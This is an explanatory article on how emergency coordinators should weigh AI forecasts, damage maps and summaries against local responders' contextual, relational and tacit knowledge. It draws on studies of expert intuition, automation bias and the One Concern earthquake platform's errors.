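# When AI recommendations and local knowledge conflict in emergency management

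## Who decides in an emergency, and what AI tools tell them

Emergency management is the work of preparing for, responding to and recovering from floods, fires, storms and other disasters. The people who do it have always had to choose between conflicting accounts of what is happening. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give them flood forecasts, camera alerts, maps of damaged buildings and draft plans. They also hear from local responders, meaning the firefighters, dispatchers, volunteers, officials and residents who have direct experience of the place or the people affected. The AI output and the local accounts sometimes point to different actions.

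In an invented example, it is nine in the evening and a flood model trained on past rainfall and river levels has rated a creekside settlement as safe for the night. The county's plan calls for evacuation only at a rating of "high". Then a volunteer who has worked on the creek for thirty years phones to say that it is about to rise. If she is right, the only road out will be under water in an hour or so. The coordinator is the person who must use this conflicting information to decide whether to wake forty households.

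### Who does what

A coordinator's powers depend on whether they work in an emergency operations centre, at a command post or in a dispatch room. An operations centre brings together staff from several agencies at a site away from the scene. *Emergency Operations Centers (EOC)*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists its usual functions as collecting, analysing and sharing information, finding and tracking resources, coordinating plans and, in some places, giving policy direction. The incident commander runs the tactical response at the scene. FEMA's *Command and Coordination* separates that job from resource support, which the operations centre provides, and from policy guidance, which groups of senior officials provide. A dispatcher takes emergency calls and sends out crews and vehicles. An archived FEMA diagram shows dispatch centres and operations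 centres away from the scene, both receiving requests and information from the incident commander and sending support back.

The word "operations" in "emergency operations center" misleads people about who is in charge. A practitioner writing in Government Technology prefers "emergency coordination center" because command stays at the scene and the center supports it.

In the United States, the power to order an evacuation rests with different officials in different states. California's emergency services office, Cal OES, says that the governor, the local governing body and certain law enforcement officers hold it. Texas law, as published by FindLaw, lets a county judge or mayor who orders an evacuation compel people to leave and authorise reasonable force to remove them. The Florida Attorney General has described an arrangement in which the governor holds the power to compel evacuation and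 an executive order passes it to local governments when the governor has not acted. Utah's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives the power to the chief law enforcement officer if the chief executive is unavailable.

Police and sheriffs then carry out most of the evacuation. In FEMA's *Evacuation Operations*, a sample plan for a fictional county, they act once the incident commander or the authority that declared the disaster directs them to. The coordinator in the creek case may therefore have no power to evacuate the settlement. If so, she decides only whether to call the mayor or the sheriff, and how strongly to urge an evacuation.

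The local emergency manager may also be working alone. Argonne National Laboratory's national survey, *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), found that more than half of US local emergency management agencies have one or fewer permanent full-time employees. Many of their directors work part-time or hold a second job, and some are volunteers. One director, quoted from the survey in Inside Climate News' *As Trump Shrinks FEMA, State and Local Emergency Managers Say They're Barely Getting By*, described local staff as "mostly just trying to keep our heads above water". The exact share is uncertain because only nearly 24% of local jurisdictions responded, according to the International Association of Emergency Managers' page *EM Capacity Study* (2025). If one-person offices were the least likely to find time for a long questionnaire, the true share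 is higher.

### What the tools take in and what they give back

An AI recommendation is an output from a learned model that states or implies an action. A learned model gets its rules from patterns in past data, while an older formula's rules come from an engineer or from physics. Few of these tools give explicit instructions. More often, a forecast becomes a recommendation because someone has tied an action to it, as the county in the creek case did when it linked evacuation to a rating of "high".

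*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), written for the non-profit research organisation RAND, catalogues the US market for AI emergency management tools. Its product descriptions give a fair idea of what coordinators see on screen.

**Hazard forecasting tools** use weather observations and the output of conventional weather models to produce local forecasts and scores for likely impact. Some flood tools also translate predicted depth and timing into recommended protective actions. Fire tools simulate how a fire might grow, which helps officials decide when and where to order people to evacuate or tell them to shelter. A fire simulator may rely mostly on equations of fire spread and use little machine learning, but the definition of AI that Jensen and colleagues adopt is broad enough to include rule-based systems.

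**Detection alerts** flag that something is happening at a certain place, such as smoke on a ridge. The systems that produce them monitor a stream of camera video, satellite or drone images, sensor readings, or news and social media posts. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes one such system, AIDR. Human annotators label a small batch of tweets, and the model learns from the labels to sort the rest. In the response to an earthquake in Pakistan, it reached 80% on AUC, a standard measure of ranking. This means that, given one relevant message and one irrelevant one, it would rank the relevant one higher about four times in five. That makes it useful for filtering a large volume of messages, but a rather weak basis for sending a crew.

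To make a damage map, a model compares images from before and after the event and assigns each building a damage category or severity rating. The software then maps these ratings and counts the affected structures. Satellite images cover a large area at low resolution, while drone images show a single site in fine detail. In RAND's podcast *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), Glen Woodbury describes the map as a way to decide where inspection on the ground is most urgent. The map therefore implies an order of visits, with streets that the model marks as undamaged inspected last.

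**Dispatch priorities.** Dispatch tools use the contents of an emergency call, the caller's location, any health details and the positions of available vehicles to rank calls or suggest which unit to send. There is little evidence on how much AI does in dispatch. Jensen and colleagues mention computer-aided dispatch only in passing. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) cites one official whose city is building AI-integrated dispatch software, but its purpose is to automate notifications that a human has approved, which is a different and less risky job than choosing which ambulance goes where.

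**Summaries and draft plans.** Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, use situation reports, messages and existing plans to produce briefings, answers to questions or a list of tasks for the next shift. Domfeh and Dancy describe DisasterResponseGPT, a research system that supplies such a model with disaster response guidelines so it can draft several action plans within seconds for a person to check. The coordinator receives fluent text in which a recommendation can be hard to spot. Leaving the volunteer's call about the creek out of a summary of sixty field messages can have the same effect as recommending against acting on it, and nobody reading only the summary would know the call was missing.

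These kinds overlap in practice. Woodbury describes a fast-moving wildfire in which a tool combines fire spread, weather, traffic, cameras and reports from the public to flag that the evacuation problem has changed, but the emergency manager still decides what to do. Jensen and colleagues found the same division across warning and evacuation products. AI detects, models and drafts, while fixed rules or people issue the orders, deliver the alerts and move the residents. The person deciding can therefore notice a disagreement between the tool and a local responder before anyone acts, if the responder's report reaches them.

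### How far such tools are in use

Jensen and colleagues counted 1,179 AI-enabled products for sale from 717 companies, using data gathered between October 2025 and March 2026. Jessica Jensen said in the podcast that the team had expected to find perhaps dozens. About 53% of the products serve disaster response, while 12% serve preparation. The researchers did not observe which products agencies use or how well they work, and nearly half of the products are general-purpose software not designed specifically for emergencies. Their search, which relied partly on language models, also favoured companies with a strong online presence.

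The best national figures on AI use come from the Argonne survey. Jensen and colleagues report that 23% of local offices and 58% of state offices had access to any AI, and only 11% at either level had it in-house. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. The survey answers are more than a year old, and the tools change from month to month. Jensen said anecdotal evidence since then points to a good deal of experimenting.

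Greenberg and Anderson offer a more recent but narrower picture. They ran workshops and interviews for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, with 49 participants from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. They found that sophisticated AI was not yet widespread among emergency managers, who most often used language models for research, note-taking, translation and planning, sometimes through personal accounts their employers had not approved. State agencies, large national charities and populous cities and counties had most of the more advanced tools, such as software that analyses images or detects incidents.

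Participants were both hopeful and uneasy about the technology. They most wanted help predicting impacts and making sense of incoming information, the tasks where an AI recommendation is most likely to conflict with a local responder's judgement. They doubted the accuracy of current models and feared that AI would weaken the human knowledge and relationships on which their profession depends. The 49 participants were invited and are not a representative sample of the field. The Markle Foundation, a charity that wants to see more AI in emergency management, launched the initiative behind both this study and RAND's, but neither study overstates how far adoption has progressed.

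The numbers may, however, understate AI use. Woodbury pointed out that emergency managers do not always recognise the AI they already have, because vendors have built it into forecasting, mapping, image analysis and translation tools. An office that reports in good faith that it has no access to AI may still be acting on the output of a machine-learning model. Its coordinator would have no particular reason to wonder what data the model had learned from, or whether that data included her creek.

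The other practical limit is connectivity. Nearly all the products on the market need a steady internet connection, Jensen said, and that connection can be among the first things lost in a flood or fire.

### The terms of a disagreement

An AI recommendation and a local judgement conflict when following them would lead to different actions. If the model predicts a rise of ten centimetres and the volunteer expects thirty, but the bank is a metre high, they disagree without conflicting, because the coordinator would do the same thing either way. The creek case is a conflict because following one source would mean leaving people in bed and following the other would mean evacuating them. Either source can be wrong, since a model can miss what is peculiar to one valley and a veteran can misjudge a storm unlike any she has seen.

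An override is a person's decision to act against the AI recommendation. The coordinator overrides the tool if she presses for evacuation despite the "safe" rating. She would also override it if the rating were "high" and she left everyone at home on the volunteer's word, but that override is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. In some places, legal duties of human oversight also affect the choice.

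To judge either source, the coordinator needs to know its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. The hit rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of real events that the source warns of. If the creek has flooded on 10 nights and the volunteer gave warning before 8 of them, her hit rate is 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the source gives warning. If she raised the alarm on 15 of 100 rainy nights when the creek stayed in its banks, her false-alarm rate is 15%.

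That 15% is easy to confuse with the share of her warnings that were false, which was about 65% (15 of 23). Residents who have gone to a school gymnasium at midnight because of a false warning will remember a rate closer to 65%. Her record may still be very good for a creek that seldom floods.

A single accuracy figure can obscure both rates. Domfeh and Dancy cite a survey of machine-learning methods that reported accuracy as high as 99% for wildfire detection. If one image in a hundred showed a fire, a detector that never raised an alert would also be 99% accurate, but its hit rate would be zero.

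Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The coordinator shows it if she reads "safe", thanks the volunteer and never asks what the volunteer has seen. Some of Greenberg and Anderson's participants had a similar worry that less experienced staff in their own offices might miss errors in a language model's output and base recommendations on them.

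People seem more likely to accept a wrong AI recommendation when they are rushed. Domfeh and Dancy describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring, a closely related tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. Participants who had 10 seconds to consider a wrong AI prediction disagreed with it 48% of the time, and those who had 25 seconds disagreed 67% of the time. Experiments that last seconds differ from a night in an operations centre, but a coordinator working alone, with the phone ringing and an hour until the road floods, would struggle to take the extra time.

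## What local responders know that the data leave out

The volunteer who phones about the creek may know several things that are missing from the flood model. She knows that the culvert under the lane blocks before the others and pushes water across the road. This is contextual knowledge, meaning knowledge of how a particular place behaves. She also knows that the man in the last house will leave only if his neighbour asks him, which is relational knowledge, or knowledge of people and the trust between them. She may also be uneasy about the sound of the water tonight without being able to tell the coordinator why. That unease may be tacit knowledge, a skill that its holder cannot fully put into words.

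A county that wants fewer conflicts between its model and its volunteers might try to collect all this as data. It would be able to record much of what matters about the culvert, but far less about the man in the last house. How much it could record about the sound would depend on whether someone interviewed her properly.

### How a place behaves

Contextual knowledge is the easiest to record. The county could survey its culverts, put a water-level gauge in the creek and map where the road floods first. A model could then use most of what the volunteer knows about an ordinary wet night.

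The survey would miss anything that has changed since, and anything the surveyor did not think to ask about. If a tree came down across the culvert this afternoon, the volunteer may be the only person who knows. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a fire at a chemical plant where the officer in charge cooled the storage tanks with water before smothering the flames with foam, which was the right order. The runoff then seeped into the basement of the building next door and created a new fire hazard. A site plan would have shown both buildings but not the runoff, which someone had to go and find.

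Local knowledge can also be out of date. A longtime responder whose experience with the creek dates from before the county widened the culvert may still expect the road to flood on nights when it won't.

### Skill that its holder cannot describe

The study of the chemical plant fire was part of a project for the US Army, which wanted to know how experienced people make decisions in seconds with lives at stake. In standard models of decision-making, people list their options, score each one and pick the highest. The psychologist Gary Klein and his co-authors doubted that anyone did this during a fire.

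Researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents that had tested them. Each officer first told the story from beginning to end, and the interviewers then built a timeline. At every point where the officer could have acted differently, they asked what he had noticed, what he had considered and why he had acted as he did.

Klein and colleagues identified 156 decision points. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what that type called for. The researchers found any sign that he had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases. Most of the officers did not feel they had been making decisions at all.

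In the researchers' account, which they called the recognition-primed decision model, the officer first reads the scene, noting the colour of the smoke, the age and materials of the building, how fast things are changing and who may be inside. He matches what he sees to a prototype, a general pattern built up from many earlier fires. Based on the match, he expects certain things to happen next and thinks of a queue of possible actions, starting with the most typical. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the first one. He orders it if it works, adjusts it if it nearly works, and otherwise moves on to the next. Meanwhile he watches whether the scene develops as he expected, and if it doesn't, he reads it again.

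One rescue shows that recognition can quickly produce a usable option but miss a better one. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from a sign support at a highway overpass. The officer first considered the standard harness, which fastens from the front, but he pictured moving her to fit it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be put on from behind, and called for one. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was made for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better.

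The mismatch step explains a more famous kind of hunch. Another officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back and turned a hose on it. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the house was getting very hot and quiet. He did not understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they usually did in his experience.

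None of this shows that officers' hunches are usually right. Klein and colleagues studied how officers decide; they did not score the decisions, and they noted some errors of judgement. They relied on the officers' memories, in a few cases of fires more than five years old. They also had to infer a good deal, because many officers could not name an alternative until the interviewer suggested one. Officers worked quite differently at an oil pumping station fire that burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. Because past experience gave them little to go on, they discussed many of their decisions for hours and eventually brought in consultants.

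Patient interviewing can turn part of a tacit skill into data. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests were positive. The nurses could not at first say how they did it, so the researchers, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, took them back through particular cases and drew up a list of cues. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later work confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

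The same method might well draw useful information from the volunteer about the sound of the creek. Once someone knows that the sound matters, a microphone could record it. But a written description of a cue can leave out much of the skill needed to recognize it. At a fire in a plastics factory, firefighters on the roof reported that it felt spongy. Their officer went up to check, since every roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people, and then ordered everyone off. Klein and colleagues concluded that nobody can describe the feel of such a roof, and that firefighters learn it only by walking on both spongy and solid roofs. An incident form could include a box for "spongy roof", but new recruits would often tick it for roofs that were safe.

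### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein studied experts whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but found that they mostly agreed.

They concluded that an intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn and the person has had a proper chance to learn it. In a regular environment, which they call "high-validity", there are stable links between identifiable cues and the events that follow. Burning buildings qualify, unlike share prices, because there are very probably early signs that a building is about to collapse. Learning the cues takes long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

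Confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. Kahneman and Klein argue that people cannot reliably tell a skilled intuition from a guess that feels right. People often feel confident because their information fits together neatly, which even weak information can do. The coordinator can therefore learn little from how certain the volunteer sounds on the phone, and more from her history with the creek.

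That history may support some of her judgements and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail.

A dispatcher gets plenty of practice from thousands of calls, but her feedback depends on what she is judging. The crew will tell her within minutes if she misunderstands an address, but she may never hear that she misjudged what is wrong with a patient unless the crew or the hospital reports back. Her sense that a caller is hiding something, which the rest of the call will often confirm or refute, therefore probably deserves more weight than her guess at a diagnosis.

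The flood veteran is a harder case. In thirty years she may have seen only three large floods, which is very little practice, and they may have had different causes. She has also watched the creek through hundreds of ordinary storms, and each time she knew by morning whether she had read it correctly. She draws on those storms when she says the creek is about to rise, but she would have only the three floods to go on if she predicted how far up the lane the water would come. A coordinator can find out which experience she is relying on by asking how often she has seen the creek like this and what happened next.

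### What a community can learn from one disaster

Memory of a single disaster can still save lives, as it did on Simeulue, an Indonesian island close to the epicentre of the December 2004 earthquake. After a tsunami devastated the island in 1907, the islanders passed down the story in tales and songs, along with their own word for the wave, *smong*, and an instruction to run for the hills if the ground shook hard and the sea drew back. The Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system in 2004, so this knowledge did not conflict with any forecast. The first wave reached parts of the island within about ten minutes. Seven of the roughly 78,000 islanders died, while the same tsunami killed well over 100,000 people on the Sumatran mainland.

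The islanders did not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since hardly anyone alive had seen a large tsunami. They had a rule instead of trained intuition, and it suited people with no practice. Anyone can recognise hard shaking and a retreating sea, which are physical signs of the danger itself. Following the rule on a false alarm meant little more than an unnecessary climb. It also helped that many villages had high ground close by.

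Memory of past disasters helped less on the Tohoku coast of north-eastern Japan in March 2011. Communities there had built breakwaters and held drills in response to large tsunamis in 1896, 1933 and 1960. Yet survivors told interviewers that many people had stayed in dangerous places because the tsunamis they had experienced before were smaller. People also expected too much of the breakwaters, and the first official warning gave tsunami heights that were far too low. About 18,500 people died or went missing. The warning came from a conventional calculation based on an early underestimate of the earthquake's size, so its failure is not evidence about machine learning.

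On Simeulue, people knew from an inherited story when to run. In Tohoku, people used their memories of past events to judge how far the water would come. A few past events are a poor guide to that, because they show that water can come at least so far but set no upper limit. If an old resident says that the creek never gets past the school, the coordinator learns only about the floods of one lifetime. She should be slower to rely on such a memory as a reason not to evacuate people than as a reason to evacuate them.

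### Knowledge that lies between people

In a large emergency, local knowledge is usually split among several people. Pak and Mostafavi (2025), in *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience*, argue that no one can see a whole disaster from a single vantage point. A mapping specialist may see water rising near an electricity substation while field crews report washed-out roads and an operations centre tracks how full the shelters are. The paper offers no new data, but interviews with ambulance crews show the same split on a smaller scale.

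Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States in June and July 2025. Regular partners said they had learned to read each other's non-verbal signals. One paramedic said that if your partner's attitude changes, you go along with it and find out why later. Technicians who worked beside paramedics learned to think beyond their own training to avoid falling behind. Crews often relied on firefighters who had arrived first to tell them what was going on.

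Nineteen of the 25 responders said that information gets distorted as it passes from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew, and one compared it to a game of telephone. A technician who worked with New York's dispatch system said that any injury, from a hurt toe to an amputation, came over as "injury major". The same technician had several times responded to a call for abdominal pain and found the patient in full cardiac arrest. A model trained only on the dispatch codes could not distinguish a minor injury from a severe one in the first example, or abdominal pain from cardiac arrest in the second.

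Whether anyone acts on local knowledge can depend on who reports it. One paramedic told Hou and colleagues that hospital staff sometimes do not take a crew's report seriously, depending on the crew's rapport with the nurses and doctors. Another was with a critical patient in a remote area and wanted to launch a helicopter, but a colleague who had not yet reached the scene said no. The two could not speak directly, so a third person relayed the findings. The paramedic blamed the dispute partly on bad communication and partly on a lack of trust. No AI was involved, but the position is much like the volunteer's, in that the person who can see the problem has to convince someone who cannot see it and does not know her.

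Hou and colleagues recruited 25 participants through professional networks, regional associations and personal referrals. Twelve were basic-level technicians with an average of about two and a half years' experience. The interviews are good evidence of how crews share knowledge, but much weaker evidence of how often that sharing fails.

Better records would help only a little with knowing who trusts whom. A county can list residents who need a lift or a wheelchair ramp, and it could add that a particular man listens to his neighbour. But the entry would become wrong if the two fell out, and the man might resent the county for keeping it. Even if the entry were accurate, the neighbour would still have to go and ask him to leave.

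### The empty post in Texas

A vacant job at a US weather office became the subject of a public argument about the value of relational knowledge. In July 2025, flash floods in central Texas, the worst of them on the Guadalupe River, killed more than 130 people, most of them in Kerr County. The National Weather Service office that covers the county had been without a warning coordination meteorologist since April, when the previous one took early retirement. The person in this job spends much of the year getting to know emergency managers, other officials and broadcasters, so that they understand the warnings and know whom to call.

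Critics, some of them former weather service staff, said the vacancy might have weakened the link between the forecasters and the county. The weather service replied that it had put extra forecasters on shift that night and issued its warnings in time. The employees' union also said the office had enough staff to issue warnings. Forecasters had issued a flood watch the afternoon before and a flash flood warning shortly after one in the morning, hours before the river peaked.

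The number of forecasters on shift shows that the office could write and send a warning, but not whether an official would have responded differently to a call from someone he had known for years. An investigator would need to find out who called whom, who answered, and what the retired meteorologist used to do on such nights. The timing of the warnings makes it hard to blame the vacancy for a forecasting failure. A coordination failure remains plausible, but the vacancy does not prove one. The case offers little evidence about AI, since the argument was about staffing and contact between human forecasters and local officials. It is still relevant to any agency that plans to automate the writing of warnings and assumes that writing them is most of the work.

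### How the knowledge is lost

Agencies commonly lose experience through retirements like the meteorologist's. Officials who spoke to Greenberg and Anderson blamed retirements, burnout and competition from private employers for the loss of institutional knowledge. One said that his jurisdiction had been prepared for a particular incident because someone had built the right capabilities years earlier. He said the staff had since trained on them less, and the people who really understood them had been around "two or three cycles of preparedness ago". An office with one employee can lose all its unwritten knowledge when that person resigns.

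Ambulance crews lose knowledge even when nobody resigns, because what they learn from a near miss or a clever improvisation often stays with the people who were there. Some of the crews in Hou and colleagues' interviews talk through a difficult call afterwards, but others do not.

The official who mentioned forgotten capabilities wanted a "living knowledge base" for training newcomers, and Greenberg and Anderson list maintaining institutional knowledge among 40 promising uses of AI. Such a tool could preserve much contextual knowledge if people have time to add to it. It would hold much less tacit knowledge, unless someone drew that out of flood veterans through interviews, as Crandall and Getchell-Reiter did with nurses. A successor could inherit the retired meteorologist's contact list but would still have to earn the trust of the people on it.

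AI could also wear away the skills of people who stay. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest this could happen if a tool makes the first judgement on every call and the dispatcher accepts it, because she gets less practice at judging and less feedback on her own judgements. This loss of skill differs from a lapse of attention, which may pass once she takes over the task again. Hou and colleagues cite research on such lapses, in which people monitoring an automated system noticed its failures more slowly than people doing the work themselves.

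Nine of the 25 clinicians in one study warned that staff, especially less experienced colleagues, could rely too much on AI and lose their skills. One paramedic feared that crews would become "just bodies that move other bodies around". Emergency managers told Greenberg and Anderson that they had a similar worry. These are opinions about the future from people in two fields where advanced AI is still uncommon, and neither study measured anyone's skill over time.

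The best measurement of how using AI affects unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. According to results published in 2025, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28% of unaided examinations before the system arrived and about 22% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop.

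The effect might be smaller or larger in emergency work. Colonoscopists look for the same few things in many patients, and their centres could count what they found. A coordinator may face a serious flood once in several years. If she came to depend on the flood model in between, no one would have a detection rate to show that her own judgement had worsened.

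## Why a model's output can be wrong for a particular place

The flood model in the creek case could be wrong for several reasons. The county may never have given it data on the culvert, or the data may predate the tree that fell this afternoon. The model may treat the whole valley as one grid square. Tonight's storm may be unlike any in its training data. The model may predict the water level at a downstream gauge, while the coordinator needs to know about the road. Or the model may be right about the water, and the volunteer and the county may disagree about how much risk justifies waking forty households.

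A coordinator has no time to examine a model in detail during a flood, but she can ask questions that distinguish one cause of error from another. The answers affect what she should check next and help her judge whether a better model would have prevented the conflict with local knowledge.

| Cause | Question to ask | Would a stronger model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Do the data include the thing the local responder is worried about? | Only if someone has recorded it somewhere |
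| Stale inputs | How old are the data for this spot, and what has changed since? | No, but newer data would |
| A grid too coarse for the site | How large an area does this one value cover? | Yes, if detailed data exist for the site |
| Conditions unlike the training data | Did the training data include events this severe in places like this? | Partly |
| A target that stands in for what matters | What exactly does the model predict, and is that what I need to know? | No |
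| A different view of acceptable cost | If everyone agreed on the probability, would they still want different things? | No |

### The shop missing from Seattle's earthquake

One Concern, a California company, sold cities a platform that predicted earthquake damage. The New York Times' *A Tech Answer To Disaster Aid Is Falling Short* (2019) reported that experts had found shortcomings in the company's tools. Most of what is publicly known about the platform's errors comes from that investigation.

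The company began as a student project at Stanford University in 2014. Ahmad Wani, a co-founder, had been visiting Kashmir when a flood reached his family's third-storey flat, and rescue helicopters seemed to him to pick people up at random. He and other graduate students trained a computer system on crowdsourced reports of shaking in past earthquakes, so that responders could find the worst-hit areas without relying on emergency calls. They later refined it with records of buildings damaged in an earthquake in Napa, California.

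In KQED's *Betting on Artificial Intelligence to Guide Earthquake Response*, the company's technology chief explained that the platform used three kinds of data: building data, including age, materials and likelihood of collapse; data on the natural setting, such as soil and elevation; and live information, such as the earthquake's magnitude, traffic and weather. Users saw a web map of the predicted damage for each block. The company promised to refine the predictions as reports came in from the ground.

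Only part of this was machine learning. The earthquake simulations used a FEMA method for predicting building damage, and another firm ran the calculations. "It's not A.I.," that firm's chief executive told The New York Times. An error on the map could come from the machine learning, the engineering method or the list of buildings that both used.

In Seattle, much of the problem was incomplete building data. T.J. McDonald, who worked in the city's emergency management office, was reviewing a simulated earthquake when he noticed that a Costco warehouse store was grey on the map. Grey meant that the platform had no analysis for the site, but a hurried reader could take it to mean "no damage". The company acknowledged that its damage calculations relied largely on residential census data and so missed many commercial areas. A census counts people where they live, so it doesn't capture the hundreds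 who may be inside a Costco at midday.

McDonald found other errors by looking at buildings he knew. The model showed heavy damage to his own office, which engineers had designed to withstand strong earthquakes. Its count of destroyed buildings was also often surprisingly high, and he realised that it was counting each flat in a tower block as a separate building.

The company revised the product twice, adding satellite imagery and other sources of building data. The missing Costco then appeared, but the entire University of Washington disappeared. Each update also predicted vastly different damage from the same simulated earthquake, so city staff had to redo nearly finished plans for sheltering displaced residents. The company's leaders replied that repeated revision was common in Silicon Valley and helped customers. It may help when a software mistake shows up the next day, but at least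 one version of this product had to be badly wrong, and nobody could be sure which without a real earthquake.

### "85 percent accurate"

Wani had repeatedly said that the platform was 85% accurate within 15 minutes of an earthquake, but a publicist for the company gave The New York Times a figure of 78%, from tests on three earthquakes in California and Washington. The percentages measured how often the platform put a block in the right damage category. Trying to explain them, Wani said the company called the figure a "key performance indicator", not accuracy.

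Zachary Lipton, who studies machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called the number meaningless without details of the testing and a comparison with a simple predictor, such as a building's age. Someone who marked every block "light" would score well wherever most blocks had light damage. The company had not published its results in peer-reviewed journals, and its communications director said it guarded its methods for competitive reasons.

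San Francisco was an early and enthusiastic customer, paying $148,000 for the first two years. Its emergency management director, Anne Kronenberg, wanted to use the predictions to decide where to send resources before structural engineers had gone out to look. Her successor, Mary Ellen Carroll, ended the contract. She said the city could not be at the cutting edge without knowing it could validate the data, and she also found the cost a burden. Seattle continued using the predictions, partly because an insurance company was paying.

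Wani replied, fairly, that he had repeatedly asked cities for better data about their buildings. He also said the company never told responders it was replacing their judgement, and he did not think errors in the product would cause more deaths. Tom Logan, a former intern, feared that a wrong map would draw attention away from people who needed help. A tool can do that without replacing anyone's judgement, because crews who go to the red blocks first reach the grey ones later.

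No earthquake had tested the predictions in Seattle or San Francisco, so the case shows faulty inputs and unstable outputs but no harm to anyone. Some of the harshest criticism came from former employees who had left on bad terms. The errors are also several years old, so they are poor evidence of how accurate today's products are. McDonald's method of finding them is still useful, and an official considering buying a damage model can start by checking the buildings she knows best.

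A stronger model might have identified the Costco from a satellite image, because the store was visible and listed in other records. But it could not have allowed for the fallen tree at the culvert if there was no record of it. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, reports that crisis monitoring often depends on informal sources, residents' observations and tacit knowledge of local weaknesses, which sensor networks alone cannot capture.

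### A road in Woodside

One Concern's platform also identified risks that an experienced local responder did not know about. Dan Ghiorso was chief of the Woodside Fire Protection District, which serves two small towns south of San Francisco. In Route Fifty's *This Small California District Discovered Earthquake Risks It Never Knew It Had*, he said the simulations confirmed the problem areas he had already identified and found new ones. Portola Road, which links the two towns, would probably liquefy in a serious earthquake, meaning that the shaking would make the wet soil beneath it behave like a fluid. The quickest detour was through a nature reserve.

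Ghiorso learned of the liquefaction risk to the roads from the tool, which filled a gap in his local knowledge. The New York Times pointed out that the state offers a free map of liquefaction zones that shows this risk, so he might have learned of it without paying. Wani replied that a typical emergency manager would not know where to look for such data, and he seems to have been right about Woodside.

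The chief's agreement with the tool is weaker evidence. He told KQED that he was "very confident" in the software because it put science behind what had been his educated guess, but he had not yet used it in a real earthquake. If his guess and the model were based on the same general ideas about old buildings and soft ground, they could agree and both be wrong.

### Old data and coarse grids

Flood planners have long used maps that go out of date without anyone noticing. Schwab writes in *Disaster relief is dangerously broken. Can AI fix it?* that many rely on static risk maps, which assume that rain falls constantly everywhere and don't change when dams burst or floodwater reshapes whole neighbourhoods. On such a map, a "500-year" flood has a 0.2% chance of happening in any year. The chairman of the Houston Parks Board told Schwab that the city had had four in 20 years. If the 0.2% were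 right and the years were independent, the chance of exactly four at a single spot would be about one in 13 million. Four across a large city are more likely, because such a flood could happen in many spots, but the simplest explanation is that Houston's map is out of date.

A machine-learning model can go out of date in the same way as these maps, which don't use machine learning. If the county trained its flood model on river levels recorded before a housing estate was built on the hillside, the model will underestimate runoff, because rain that the soil once absorbed now runs off the roofs. Retraining would help once enough storms had occurred since the estate was built to provide new data. Until then, the coordinator should ask the volunteer what has changed upstream.

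A model with current, correct data can still miss a flooded settlement if it averages over a larger area. Suppose it divides the valley into squares one kilometre across and gives each square a single water depth. The settlement covers five of the hundred hectares in its square. If one metre of water covers the settlement and the rest of the square is dry, the average depth is five centimetres, which would look harmless on most maps. The volunteer's account of the lane and the model's average for the square would both be correct. A model with smaller squares would resolve this conflict if someone had surveyed the ground in enough detail.

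The accuracy of a damage map depends partly on the resolution of its images. Thomas Manzini, a researcher at Texas A&M University, helped build CLARKE, a system that detects damage to buildings and roads in drone images. His team trained it on images of 21,000 buildings from 10 disasters, and responders used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. In *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*, an article from Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions, Manzini explained that the team's review of those two deployments found more problems with sensor quality and image resolution than with socioeconomic factors.

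The same house can therefore get one label from a satellite image and another from a drone image. A hole in a roof that is obvious in a drone image may be smaller than one pixel in a satellite image. Manzini said that people are good at combining the two images, while AI systems struggle with data from different sources. More computing power would not necessarily help, because such a model learns from labels people gave earlier images. If those people worked from satellite images, they marked houses as undamaged whenever they could not see the damage, and a model that copied them perfectly would repeat the mistake. When a resident reports a wrecked house on a street that the map shows as intact, the coordinator's first check is whether the map was made from satellite or drone images.

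### Events the model has not met before

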